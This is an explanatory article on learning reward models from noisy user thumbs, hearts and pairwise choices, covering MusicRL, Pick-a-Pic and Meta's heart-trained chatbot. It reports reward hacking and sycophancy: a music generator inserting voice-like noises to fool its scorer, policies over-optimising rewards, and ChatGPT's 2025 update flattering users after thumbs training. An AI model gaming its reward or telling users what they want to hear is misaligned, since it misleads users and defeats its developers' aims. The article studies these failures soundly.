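# Learning reward models from noisy consumer thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback

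## How ratings train a reward model, and how a reward model trains a policy

Many AI products let users rate their outputs. A chatbot may put a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down under each reply, and a music generator may offer two clips and ask the listener to mark the better one. Companies use these ratings to track how well a product is doing, and some also use them as training data. Engineers first train a reward model, a second AI model that takes a request and an output and returns a score predicting how much users will like the output. They then adjust the product's own model so that its outputs score higher. This is a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which AI companies have long used to turn raw language models into assistants, mostly with ratings from paid workers. Ratings from a product's own users cost far less, but companies have far less control over them,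 and researchers disagree about whether the savings justify the loss of control.

Researchers call the generative model being trained the "policy," a term from reinforcement learning for a rule that gives each possible action a probability. A chatbot's actions are its replies, so the chatbot is a policy that gives each possible reply to a prompt a probability.

### What a tap records

A pairwise choice is a user's pick of the better of two outputs for the same prompt. *MusicRL* (Cideron, Girgin and colleagues, 2024) describes an example in which Google put its text-to-music model MusicLM on a public website. Each prompt produced two 20-second clips, and the user could give one of them a trophy. The site gave no instructions about what to listen for. After dropping users who had not played both clips, the team had 300,000 pairs. A trophy doesn't show whether the winner was excellent or merely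 less bad, how clearly it won, or why the user preferred it (a better melody, for example, or a crackle in the other clip).

Binary feedback is a mark on a single output, such as a thumb or a heart. Users of chat assistants typically see one response at a time, as *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) points out, so they can usually only rate that response, not compare it with another. A thumbs-up therefore doesn't show whether the user would have liked another reply better. People also differ in how pleased they must be before they press anything.

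Users rarely rate an assistant's responses. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, found heart reactions on about 0.1% of the messages that Meta's chatbot sent. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, counted thumbs on roughly 200 of 36,000 turns with a coding assistant inside Google, and attributed the scarcity to users having little reason to interrupt their work. Hong and colleagues found 65 dislikes in 40,000 sessions with a Chinese assistant.

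Anyone who trains on binary feedback has to decide how to label replies that nobody rated. Han and colleagues labelled a reply 1 if it had a heart and 0 if it did not, so an unrated reply got the same label as one the user hated. Each of their training examples held up to ten turns of conversation, the latest prompt, the reply and the label. Anthropic stores the entire related conversation when a user presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

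### Turning choices into scores

Engineers usually build a reward model from an existing generative model by replacing the part that outputs the next word (or the next slice of sound) with a part that outputs a single number. The knowledge inherited from the generative model matters. When Cideron and colleagues trained a reward model from scratch, it predicted trophies no better than chance.

Training on pairs needs a link between two scores and one pick. The standard link is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two outputs to the same prompt. Then

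P(user prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The logistic function σ squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1, and equal scores give 0.5. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, liken the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' points gives the odds of a win. Training then consists of making the following loss small, on average, over all the recorded choices:

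loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

Suppose the reward model gives clip A a score of 1.2 and clip B a score of 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the predicted chance that the user prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.8)) = 0.69. If the user prefers A, the loss is −log 0.69 = 0.37. If the user prefers B, the loss is −log 0.31 = 1.17. Training changes the gap in proportion to the probability the model gave the losing clip, which is 0.31 if A wins and 0.69 if B wins. Over many thousands of pairs, the scores settle where the predicted preferences fit the recorded ones about as well as the model allows.

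The reward model's predictions depend only on the differences between scores. Adding 5 to every score changes no prediction, so the scores have no natural zero. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) shifted their scores so that human-written summaries averaged 0.

Bradley–Terry also puts everyone's taste on one scale, so where users differ, fitting it amounts to holding a vote. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) show that in the idealised case of unlimited data and a reward model that can give any output any score, the resulting ranking matches the Borda count. This voting rule ranks each output by its average chance of beating a randomly drawn rival. An output that nearly everyone finds acceptable can therefore outrank one that many people love and many others hate.

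A single thumb has no rival to subtract. Here the reward model turns its score s for the one output into a probability of a positive mark, p = σ(s), and the loss is the cross-entropy

loss = −[z log p + (1 − z) log(1 − p)],

where z is 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down (or, with Meta's hearts, for no heart). For any one label, only one of the two terms is non-zero. At p = 0.69 a thumbs-up gives a loss of 0.37 and a thumbs-down 1.17. These are the same numbers as before, because the Bradley–Terry loss is this formula applied to a difference between two scores.

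That difference matters because the same person, in the same mood, judges both outputs in a pair as answers to the same prompt. Whatever makes that person generous or grumpy adds equally to both scores and cancels out. A thumb rates only one output, so these effects remain in the rating. In *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving chat models in a live product, the ratio of positive to negative marks varied widely between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a reward model could predict thumbs by recognising the kind of request, without assessing the quality of the reply.

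Hearts appear on one message in a thousand, so a model that always predicted "no heart" would be right 99.9% of the time. Han and colleagues therefore raised the share of hearts in their million training examples to 10%. This inflates every predicted probability, but if the extra hearts are a fair sample of all hearts, the scores should keep the same order, and picking the best of several candidate replies depends only on that order.

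### Training the policy against the scores

Once the reward model exists, the policy can train for a long time without new human ratings. The policy produces an output for a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Stiennon and colleagues repeated this a million times in their summarisation project at OpenAI, according to OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*.

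With nothing else in the objective, the policy would drift towards whatever the reward model happens to overrate. So developers add a cost for drifting:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here x is a prompt, y an output, π the policy and π_ref the reference policy, usually a frozen copy of the model from which training started. E[r(x, y)] is the average score of the outputs the policy produces. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, again over the policy's own outputs, of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)). It is zero when the two models give every output the same probability, and it grows as they part. The constant β sets how many points of score a given amount of drift costs. (Halpern and colleagues write the constant the other way up, so that in their survey a larger β means a weaker penalty.)

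If a gushing reply has probability 0.001 under the reference policy and 0.5 under the new one, the log of the ratio is 6.2, and with β at 0.1 the penalty lowers that reply's score by 0.62. This penalty outweighs a reward advantage of 0.3 over the alternatives but not one of 3 points, so a high enough score can still justify a large shift. The objective has an exact solution, which reweights the reference policy by an exponential of the score.

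Stiennon and colleagues use the KL term to help prevent the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output, and to keep outputs close to those the reward model saw in training, where its scores are meaningful. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), labellers judged only the style of a passage, and the researchers also relied on the KL term to keep the text coherent and on topic.

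Some teams prefer rejection sampling, in which the policy generates several outputs and trains on the one the reward model scores highest. Han and colleagues did this with four candidates and added a KL penalty. They used the heart-based reward model alongside two others, for helpfulness and safety, that they had trained on paid annotators' choices.

Before a full release, the company may run an A/B test, in which randomly chosen users get the new model and the others keep the old one. OpenAI looks at thumbs, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns in such tests. But the company may have trained the model on the same kind of feedback. Ziegler and colleagues raised this worry about their paid labellers. They pointed out that if the same people provide the training data and evaluate the result, a good rating shows that training has fitted the model to their judgements, but not whether those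 judgements capture what anyone cares about.

### From paid raters to users

The KL penalty predates its use with human ratings. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) used reinforcement learning to further train a network that predicted the next note of a melody, penalizing KL divergence from a frozen copy of the original network. The reward came from hand-written rules of music theory and, in a second experiment, from measures of how useful a molecule might be as a drug. They added the penalty because such rewards are incomplete and hard to trust, a reason that applies equally to rewards from people.

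Christiano and colleagues had contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of a task, watch pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and pick the better clip in three to five seconds. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Ziegler and colleagues then trained a language model, GPT-2, using a reward model learned from human choices and a KL penalty. They asked labellers to pick the best of four continuations, having found that people struggle to give consistent absolute scores. Stiennon and colleagues had labellers compare pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. Judges preferred the summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter model to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times the size trained only by imitation. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement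 Learning and Human Feedback*, trace later general chat models back through this line of work.

Much of the progress between 2019 and 2020 came from managing the raters. Ziegler and colleagues sent a labelling firm written instructions and about 100 worked examples, but the firm's labellers matched the researchers' choices only 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on summaries. Random guessing gives 25%, and the researchers matched one another about 60% of the time. The resulting summariser mostly copied whole sentences from the source, possibly because some labellers used copying as a quick check for accuracy.

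For the next project, OpenAI hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour rather than by the summary. It onboarded them, answered their questions in a chat room, held one-to-one video calls and kept checking how often they agreed with the researchers. When choosing between two options, the contractors agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

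Nobody tells users with a thumb button what counts as a good answer or checks their ratings, and they rate when they like. Hong and colleagues suggest that a dislike is an immediate reaction, made without deliberation. But users have the advantage of rating answers to their own requests. They know what they meant by "upbeat workout music," for example, which a contractor has to guess.

Cideron and colleagues give similar reasons for preferring users' ratings to those of paid raters. Paid raters often live in different countries from a product's users, which matters for taste in music. They rate for money, while users are playing with something that interests them. Cost often keeps paid datasets below 100,000 comparisons, while a popular product can collect many times more. Han and colleagues add that annotators who follow guidelines express the researchers' idea of a good answer, which may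 not be the users' idea. These arguments seem right, but they concern whose taste the labels express, and taste is only part of what makes an answer good. Nam and colleagues note that a developer may be frustrated by a correct response they do not understand, or satisfied with a plausible one that contains a subtle mistake.

### Three ways for a rating to mislead

Random label error occurs when labels are flipped by chance, in no consistent direction, such as when someone aims for the thumbs-up and hits the thumbs-down. Christiano and colleagues allowed for it by assuming that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, however obvious the right choice is.

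Systematic bias favours the same kind of output each time. OpenAI's contractors tended to prefer longer summaries despite being supervised, and the models ended up writing summaries of the maximum permitted length. Ten times as many labels from the same people would only have given a more precise estimate of that preference.

Feedback propensity is the probability that a user leaves any rating on a given output. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, illustrate it with copying, which developers can treat as a sign of approval. People often copy a good factual answer into their notes, but they rarely copy a chatty reply, even one they enjoyed. In their model, a positive mark appears only if the user both likes the output and acts on that preference. Suppose users like 80% of each kind of reply, and copy 50% of the factual answers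 they like but only 2% of the chatty replies they like. They then copy 40% of all factual answers and 1.6% of all chatty replies, and a reward model that counts every uncopied reply as a failure will badly underrate the chatty ones.

### Four views of the practice

Developers and researchers have drawn four different conclusions about what to do with such data.

- Casual pairwise choices are usable as they come, provided there are enough of them. Cideron and colleagues' 300,000 trophies are the leading example.
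- Developers can optimise reactions to single responses directly, if they balance them against other goals. Han and colleagues did so with hearts.
- The labels need repair before anyone trains on them, because a missing mark is not a dislike and some outputs attract marks more readily than others. Wang and colleagues take this position.
- User approval should not be a training target at all. The case that gave this view its force is OpenAI's April 2025 update to ChatGPT, which added thumbs data as a reward signal, among other changes, and made the model sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear at the expense of accuracy or of their interests. *CharacterFlywheel* stops short of a full ban: its developers use models of user signals to help rank candidate outputs, but do not train the policy directly against them.

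These camps disagree about how much labelling error more data can overcome, how much damage a penalty for diverging from the reference policy can prevent, and whether the outputs that users rate highly are the ones that benefit them.

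## The case that many casual choices between two outputs are good enough

Defenders of casual choices argue that a product exists for its users, so a user who prefers clip A to clip B cannot be wrong about that preference, and paid raters have no standing to overrule it. The AI researcher Jim Fan made this argument about the image generator Midjourney in a comment that Willison (2023) reposted. Fan guessed that Midjourney was counting a user's decision to enlarge one image out of several as a vote for that image, and called such votes "cheap to collect, and exactly aligned with what your user base wants." Fan also expected the advantage to compound, because more users improve the training and a better product attracts more users.

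Defenders also distrust the instructions given to raters. Cideron and colleagues point out that paid raters need them, because someone with no stake in the music must learn what the task's designer wants. But a rater told to listen for melody will mark down a clip with a dull melody and a wonderful groove, even if a user with no instructions would prefer it.

One listener's pick is weak evidence about which clip is better, since the listener may be distracted or have unusual taste. But a company only needs to know what listeners prefer on average. If their errors aren't biased in one direction, a few hundred thousand picks can reveal a preference too small to detect with a few hundred.

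### From trophies to a better music model

MusicRL, a Google DeepMind project, is the fullest published test of this argument in music. It collected 300,000 choices between two clips from uninstructed users. The reward model started as a copy of MusicLM, which generates music as a sequence of audio tokens, or short slices of sound. It takes the prompt and a clip's tokens and returns a single Bradley–Terry score. The team trained it on 285,000 pairs and held back 15,000. On the held-back pairs, it gave the higher score to the user's favourite 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Members of the team then tried the same task on 156 pairs and also matched the users 60% of the time. With so few pairs, the team's true rate could be anywhere from about 52% to 68%.

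Next came reinforcement learning. The policy generated music for millions of captions, including the users' own prompts and descriptions of 150,000 popular songs written by a language model. No human recordings entered at this stage. The training objective, slightly tidied, was to maximise

J = (1 − α) · Σₜ log π(aₜ | sₜ) · (Rₜ − V(sₜ)) − α · Σₜ KL(π(· | sₜ) ‖ π_ref(· | sₜ)).

Here aₜ is the audio token that the policy picks at step t, sₜ is everything it has generated so far, and Rₜ is the reward from that step onwards. V(sₜ) is a second network's forecast of that reward. If the reward is higher than the forecast, the bracket is positive and training makes the clip's tokens more likely; if it is lower, training makes them less likely. Subtracting the forecast makes the updates less erratic without changing their average direction. This method is called REINFORCE and dates from 1992. The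 last term is the KL penalty, applied at every token, with the original MusicLM as the reference policy. In the ICML version of the paper, Cideron and colleagues give α as 0.001, so the reward had 99.9% of the weight.

The team ran this for 5,000 steps, then chose the model from step 2,000 based on its scores and on listening to its music, and called it MusicRL-U. They hired raters with more than six years' experience of listening to varied styles to evaluate it. Three raters scored each pair of clips from 1 to 5, for 101 prompts, based on match to the prompt, sound quality and overall appeal. MusicRL-U beat the original MusicLM in 74% of the comparisons that were not ties.

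The team also trained a model, MusicRL-R, without any user choices. Its reward combined two automatic scores. MuLan, an existing model, measured how well the audio matched a text, and a second model, trained on 5,000 clips each rated by three people, predicted sound quality. The team then trained MusicRL-R for 1,000 more steps on the user-choice reward to produce MusicRL-RU.

| Model | What the reward measured | Win rate over MusicLM, ties excluded | Mean rating (1 to 5) |
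|---|---|---|---|
| MusicLM | no reward training | n/a | 3.07 |
| MusicRL-R | prompt match and sound quality | 83% | 3.54 |
| MusicRL-U | predicted user choices | 74% | 3.54 |
| MusicRL-RU | prompt match and sound quality, then user choices | 87% | 3.82 |

Raters rated MusicRL-R and MusicRL-U about equally. So 300,000 trophies did roughly as well as an existing text-matching model plus 15,000 paid ratings of sound quality, which is a modest result for so much data. There is better evidence that the trophies were useful in the fact that MusicRL-RU beat MusicRL-R 66% of the time. Longer training alone probably doesn't explain that gain, because the team had run MusicRL-R for 20,000 steps and judged it best at 10,000. The users' choices seem to have contained information that the two automatic scores lacked.

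The policy also began to over-optimise the user-choice reward in under 2,000 steps, while the other two rewards took about 10,000 steps to optimise. Past that point, its outputs' MuLan score for matching the prompt fell sharply, and the KL penalty was too light to prevent this. The team therefore used the user-choice reward last and briefly, and found that this order worked better than training on all three rewards together.

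### How a 60% scorer can produce a 74% win rate

A scorer that is wrong on two pairs in five can still improve a model this much because accuracy on users' picks and the trained model's win rate measure different things. The held-back pairs came from one model answering one prompt twice, so the two clips were often about equally good, and even a perfect judge of music would have had little basis for choosing. Training can improve the model without settling these close calls. It can repeatedly move the policy towards whatever the winners have slightly more of, until its clips differ from the old ones by far more than two old clips usually differ from each other.

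As an invented example, suppose ten traits make a clip more appealing (a steady beat, a clean ending and so on), each appears at random in half of MusicLM's clips, and each raises the odds of a clip being picked by 25%. The number of traits in two random clips usually differs by only one or two. A scorer that knew all ten traits perfectly would still predict only 59% of users' picks, because users choose almost at random between such similar clips. If the policy were then trained until every clip had all ten traits, the new clips would have five more than the old ones on average, and users would prefer them about 75% of the time.

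In *TuneJury*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) report the pattern that this explanation predicts. They trained an open scorer for generated music on about 17,500 pairs and tested it on 2,035 others. It was right 71% of the time overall, about 46% of the time when its two scores were nearly equal, and about 97% of the time when they were furthest apart. The 97% figure is somewhat inflated because some of the test pairs came from a dataset that pairs only songs with clearly different expert ratings.

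Comparing MusicRL's reward scores with its raters' preferences suggests that much of the rise in score was not improvement that listeners could hear. During training, the average score from the reward model trained on user choices rose from −1.5 to more than 1.5. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 3 points means that users should prefer the new clips about 95% of the time. The raters preferred them 74% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of about 1 point. The comparison is loose because the raters were not the users and the 74% excludes ties.

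Collecting many choices reinforces consistent mistakes as well as weak preferences. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Text-to-Music Generation with Human Preference Rewards*, used the TuneJury scorer to train a small generator of instrumental music. They labelled each training clip with its score so that they could later ask the generator for high-scoring music. The scorer partly tracked whether a clip contained singing, and the generator learned to insert voice-like noises that raised its score. The researchers fixed this by removing the vocals before scoring the training clips, which reduced the output's distance from real instrumental music, on a standard measure, from 0.515 to 0.337. Most of the scorer's training pairs came from paid crowdworkers, so the problem is not limited to users' choices.

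### What the users were judging

Nobody told the users what to listen for, so Cideron and colleagues tried to infer from the reward model what had guided their choices. When they retrained the model without the text of the prompt, its accuracy hardly changed. They also found that users had picked the clip with the better MuLan match to the prompt 51.6% of the time, which is close to chance.

They then shortened the audio, reasoning that sound quality stays fairly constant through a clip, so a few seconds should be enough to judge it. With three to five seconds of audio, accuracy fell from 60% to 56%. Users picked the clip with the higher predicted sound quality 53.3% of the time. The team concluded that users were responding mostly to "musicality," a general pleasantness that takes time to hear and that neither automatic score captures.

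The second test supports this conclusion better than the first. Both clips in a pair came from the same model and prompt, so they may have matched the prompt about equally well. If so, the first test gave users little chance to show that they cared about the match. A listener who asks for bagpipes and gets a piano piece might care a great deal. The second test's result, from shortened clips, is harder to dismiss, although shortening a clip would also remove a burst of noise in its fifteenth second.

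Evidence from pairs that differ more supports the same conclusion. *Music Arena* (2025) describes a public website where a user enters a prompt, hears tracks from two music generators, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both bad." *CMI-RewardBench* (2026) fitted these votes to predicted scores for musicality and for prompt match, and found that musicality accounted for most of the preference. In the TuneJury tests, giving the scorer the prompt as well as the audio changed its choice on 169 of the 2,035 pairs. Of those 169, it was right on 89 with the prompt and 80 without it. Kim and colleagues caution that such results could mean either that listeners care more about musicality or that musicality is just easier for a model to detect in audio than a match with a text.

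A policy trained on users' choices can drift from what they asked for. MusicRL-U's predicted sound quality rose from 3.5 to 4 on a five-point scale, but its MuLan score, which measures how closely the music matches the prompt, fell from 0.58 to 0.55. The loss is small at the checkpoint the team kept, but a user who wants a particular kind of music could notice a larger one.

### What MusicRL leaves untested

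The paper acknowledges a gap in its central argument. It holds that users are the right judges, but paid raters evaluated the new model. Nobody measured whether the people who gave the trophies, or people like them, preferred it. The raters' verdict is still some evidence that casual choices are useful, because experienced listeners who made none of those choices liked the model trained on them. But it doesn't show that training on users' choices serves users better than training on raters' choices would.

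The clips in the dataset also came from the public site's version of MusicLM, while the team trained a simplified version that produced 30-second clips, so they had to average the reward model's scores for the first and last 20 seconds. Cideron and colleagues suggest collecting new choices from the model in training and repeating the cycle. They also suggest keeping only the examples where users showed a clear preference, which they had not done. Awarding a trophy is optional, but undecided users can still award one.

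The largest omission is how accuracy changes with the number of pairs, which neither the main text nor the appendices report. The team's accuracy plot shows only how it changes over repeated passes through the same data. Perhaps 30,000 pairs would have done nearly as well, or three million much better. Outsiders cannot find out because the dataset is still private, as *Aligning Generative Music AI with Human Preferences* (Herremans and Roy, 2025) notes.

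TuneJury gives some reason to doubt that volume matters most. With about 17,500 training pairs, it matched 72% of the votes in a benchmark of 1,340 Music Arena pairs. When Kim and colleagues removed all Music Arena votes from its training data, it still matched 69%. The 72% is not directly comparable with MusicRL's 60%, because Music Arena's pairs are easier. They come from different generators, and undecided users can declare a tie. Still, a scorer that learned from crowdworkers and professional musicians predicted ordinary users' votes fairly well, which weakens the claim that only users can supply the signal.

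Two of the TuneJury researchers also voted on 30 of the Music Arena pairs without seeing the users' votes. One agreed with the users on 19 pairs and the other on 21, while the two researchers agreed with each other on 26. The sample is tiny, but if the disagreement with users came only from differences in taste, the researchers should have disagreed with each other about as often. The users may have known what they wanted from the prompt when the researchers did not, or some users may have voted carelessly. Defenders of casual choices need the first explanation to account for much of the disagreement, and these votes cannot separate the two.

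### Pick-a-Pic

Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) ran a similar experiment with images in *Pick-a-Pic* and published the data. They built a free web app in which a user writes a prompt, sees two images, and picks one or declares a tie. The app then replaces the losing image with a new one, and this continues until the user changes the prompt. In a pilot, showing two images with a tie button led to better engagement and more agreement between users than showing four images at a time or two images without a tie button.

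By the time of the paper, 6,394 people had used the app to make 968,965 choices on 66,798 prompts, or about 150 choices per person. The team had found these people through Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit. A very large number of choices can therefore reflect the taste of a fairly small group of enthusiasts. Cideron and colleagues list this among their concerns about user data in the ICML version of their paper, warning that a dominant demographic could push other musical styles aside.

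The team policed these casual choices. Users had to log in with a Gmail or Discord account and were at first limited to 1,000 choices each. The team banned people who judged implausibly fast, ran several copies of the app at once, or generated sexual or otherwise unsuitable images. MusicRL's only reported filter was less strict, requiring just that the user had played both clips.

Kirstain and colleagues trained a scorer called PickScore on 583,747 of the choices, starting from CLIP-H, a model that measures how well an image fits a text. They used a Bradley–Terry loss that counts a tie as half a win for each image. Training took less than an hour on eight GPUs. In the test, a prediction got one point if it matched the user's answer and half a point if only one of the two was a tie. Under this rule, random guessing scored 56.8%, the unmodified CLIP-H 60.8%, human experts 68.0%, and PickScore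 70.5%.

Kirstain and colleagues call this "superhuman performance," which is somewhat overstated, because the experts were the researchers' friends and colleagues and saw the prompt without knowing what its author had in mind. The result does support the idea that strangers are poor judges of what a user wants. Results from two rival scorers also hint at this. One was trained on about 25,000 choices by members of an image-generation community on Discord and reached 66.7% on the same test. The other was trained on 136,892 examples that crowdworkers labelled according to written criteria and reached 61.1%. However, the scorers also differed in design, so the source of the labels may not explain the whole gap, and the test itself consisted of users' choices.

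PickScore improved images without any training of the generator. For each of 100 prompts, the team made 100 images, using five random starting points and 20 wordings of the prompt, and selected the one PickScore rated highest. Human judges preferred the selected image to a random one from the same hundred 82% of the time, and to a single image from the plain prompt 71.4% of the time. Selecting from a hundred images lets even a moderately accurate scorer benefit from large differences in quality, much as MusicRL's training did. PickScore also ranked whole models well, a task in which errors on single pairs can average out. Across 45 model variants, its rankings correlated at 0.79 with those from real users' choices, compared with 0.31 for CLIP-H. Like the MusicLM users' reward model, PickScore sometimes scored the more attractive image above the one that fitted the prompt.

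### Later generators

Researchers still train on these choices. *FestDPO* (2026) fine-tunes two fast image generators on a second, larger release of the Pick-a-Pic data. It measures the results partly with PickScore, so the training data and the metric come from the same pool of users, but it also includes a human study on 80 prompts. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) uses the dataset's user identifiers to fit a separate reward for each of the 631 people who made the most choices. This is one answer to the objection that a single score averages away differences in taste, but it works only for people who have made a great many choices.

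Commercial companies say less about their methods. Midjourney invites its users to "rating parties," which look like Pick-a-Pic but are less casual, because the company chooses what users compare and tells them what to look for. In *V8 Rating Party!*, users see two images and select the more beautiful one according to their own taste, or skip the pair if they are unsure. The prompts come at random from the whole community, so raters usually did not write the prompt and have no private knowledge of what its author wanted. Some of the images are deliberately plain or even bad, to help the system learn. Midjourney used one round mainly to learn what is bad and the next to learn what is good, and told participants that the ratings were "very serious." *High-res rating* asked for a new round at full resolution, because earlier rounds had never covered it.

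Suno, which sells AI-generated music, relies on choices users make within its product. The company told Amplify Partners (2025), a venture capital firm, that when two songs are equally good according to its model and a person prefers one, the choice gives Suno information the model lacked. Its chief executive, Mikey Shulman, says in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Suno's Mikey Shulman* that Suno feeds users' preferences back into its models through reinforcement learning. He also agrees with the interviewer that sycophancy is much less of a worry for music than for chatbots, which is plausible because a song makes few factual claims that flattery could distort. Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026) reports that the company trained its v6 models, released in September 2026, on licensed music and user data, and carried over what it had learned about preferences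 from earlier models.

Shulman said that Suno can measure a 10% or 15% listener preference for a new model over an old one, but that this margin does not reliably predict how much users will love the model or how fast the product will grow after its release.

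## The case that thumbs and hearts on single responses can be optimised directly

Most chatbot ratings are thumbs or hearts on a single reply. Defenders of training on these ratings argue that who gives a rating matters more than its form. An annotator follows a rulebook, while a user who taps a heart asked the question and will later decide whether to come back. Han and colleagues, who give the fullest public account of this approach in their work on Meta's chatbot, write that at Meta's scale "the true objective is not to satisfy an annotator."

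The defenders also argue that if users' hearts reflect stable tastes, a model that predicts hearts should forecast how the same users will react to the next version of the chatbot. A company can test this forecast, and hearts don't have to measure satisfaction perfectly for it to work. Han and colleagues, who call hearts "practical proxies," don't claim that they do.

### Why Meta chose hearts

The team wanted a signal that was plentiful, easy to read as good or bad, and linked to whether people keep using the product. They admit that such choices often begin with "vibes," but they also used logistic regression to test how well the share of a new user's first-day messages that received a given mark predicted whether that user was still active 8 to 14 days later. They controlled for differences in first-day use, such as the number of prompts.

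Users had 1.08 times the odds of returning when the heart share was 10 percentage points higher. For the same difference in thumbs-up and thumbs-down, the odds ratios were 1.05 and 0.93. Odds are the chance of returning divided by the chance of not returning. If 30% of users normally came back, these ratios would correspond to return rates of about 31.6% for hearts, 31.0% for thumbs-up and 28.5% for thumbs-down. Thumbs-down therefore predicted departure almost as strongly as hearts predicted return. The team chose hearts partly because they tended to mark warm, encouraging replies.

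The regression gives only weak support to training on hearts. People who already enjoy chatbots may both give hearts and return, in which case getting more hearts would not make anyone return. Ten percentage points is also an enormous change for a reaction that appears on 0.1% of messages. The largest increase Meta achieved by training was 28%, from 0.1% to 0.128% of messages. Even if hearts caused people to return, that increase would raise the odds of returning by about 0.02%, assuming the regression's ratio means hearts per message.

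### A reward model for a rare event

Because hearts were a hundred times as common in the training data as in live traffic, the reward model's predictions are far too high to use as live heart rates. The correction is simple if Han and colleagues dropped messages with no reaction at random. At the live rate, collecting 100,000 hearts takes 100 million messages, of which 99.9 million have no heart. A training set of a million examples with 10% hearts would include 900,000 of those, or one in 111.

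Now take a reply that the reward model gives a 20% chance of a heart. In the training set, replies like it had one heart for every four without. In live traffic each of those four stands for 111 replies, so the ratio is one heart to 444 replies without, or about 0.22%. In general,

live odds = predicted odds × (0.001 / 0.999) ÷ (0.1 / 0.9) ≈ predicted odds / 111.

The correction subtracts log 111, or about 4.7, from every score before it goes into the logistic function. It does not account for replies that users liked but did not give a heart.

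The team tested the reward model on 5,000 conversations from after the last training example. Given one reply with a heart and one without, it scored the hearted reply higher 85% of the time. The two replies came from different conversations, so much of this accuracy could come from recognising the kind of request, which doesn't help in choosing among several replies to one prompt. This could also explain much of the gap between the 85% and the 60% for MusicRL's reward model.

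Han and colleagues tested whether labels on single responses can teach a model to choose between two, using a public dataset from Anthropic in which people had picked the more helpful of two responses. They threw away one response from each pair at random and labelled the other 1 if it had won and 0 if it had lost. A reward model trained on these single labels was about 3% less accurate at picking winners than one trained on the full pairs, and the gap became marginal beyond 100,000 examples.

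So the training method can work without a second response for comparison. But the labels in this test were much cleaner than real hearts, because each came from comparing two answers to the same prompt and every response had a label.

### Forecasting the reaction to a new model

The best evidence for the defenders' claim comes from ten earlier versions of Meta's chatbot, none of which the team had trained to attract hearts. Han and colleagues had each version answer the same 10,000 prompts and averaged the reward model's scores for each version. These averages had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in how often users gave hearts when Meta tested those versions on live users.

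Ten versions is a small sample, but a standard 95% interval still runs from about 0.80 to 0.99. The type of conversation can't explain this result, because every version answered the same prompts. The reward model must have detected something about the replies themselves, and averaging over thousands of prompts cancelled many of its errors on individual prompts.

Han and colleagues therefore recommend using the score to block releases that would lower the rate of heart reactions. They would combine it with separate checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety, because the score mostly tracks a positive tone. They report that several other user signals are about as predictable as hearts, but slow outcomes such as retention are much harder to model.

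A high correlation across models not trained to earn hearts doesn't guarantee that the score stays reliable once a policy is trained to maximise it. The team next tested whether it does.

### What happened when Meta trained for hearts

Han and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 by rejection sampling, with four candidates per prompt and a KL penalty. Each of the three reward models had its own prompts: instructions and reasoning problems for helpfulness, attempts to provoke harmful answers for safety, and ordinary user messages for hearts.

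Separate prompts let the safety model correct a flaw in the heart model. Users rarely heart a refusal, even a proper one, so the heart model gave some proper refusals low scores. The team tried filtering such examples out of the heart model's training data. This had little effect, so they relied on the safety reward instead.

Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in every run. The weight on hearts was 0 in the baseline, 0.1 in the "moderate" model and 0.3 in the "aggressive" one. Meta then randomly assigned users to one of the three models, and each model answered at least a million prompts.

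| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Live hearts per million replies, approximately | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Average heart score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7% with the moderate model and 28% with the aggressive one. The average heart score had risen by 18% and 33%, so the forecast was somewhat too high but in the right direction. Both forecasts fall within the 95% intervals for the live results, roughly 1% to 19% for the moderate model and 19% to 37% for the aggressive one.

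Those intervals are probably too narrow. Han and colleagues treated every prompt as an independent trial, but Meta randomised users, and one enthusiastic user can leave many hearts. The aggressive model's gain is large enough to remain statistically significant despite this. The moderate model's gain would no longer be significant at the 5% level if the clustering of hearts by user raised the variance by more than about 17%.

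The paper reports helpfulness losses of 4% for the moderate model and 16% for the aggressive one. These percentages are hard to interpret because a Bradley–Terry score has no natural zero. The gaps between the scores are more informative. If these are raw scores, gaps of 0.07 and 0.25 mean that annotators would prefer the baseline's reply to the moderate model's about 52% of the time, and to the aggressive model's about 56% of the time. On this reading, the moderate model lost very little helpfulness, and the aggressive model's loss was noticeable but not severe.

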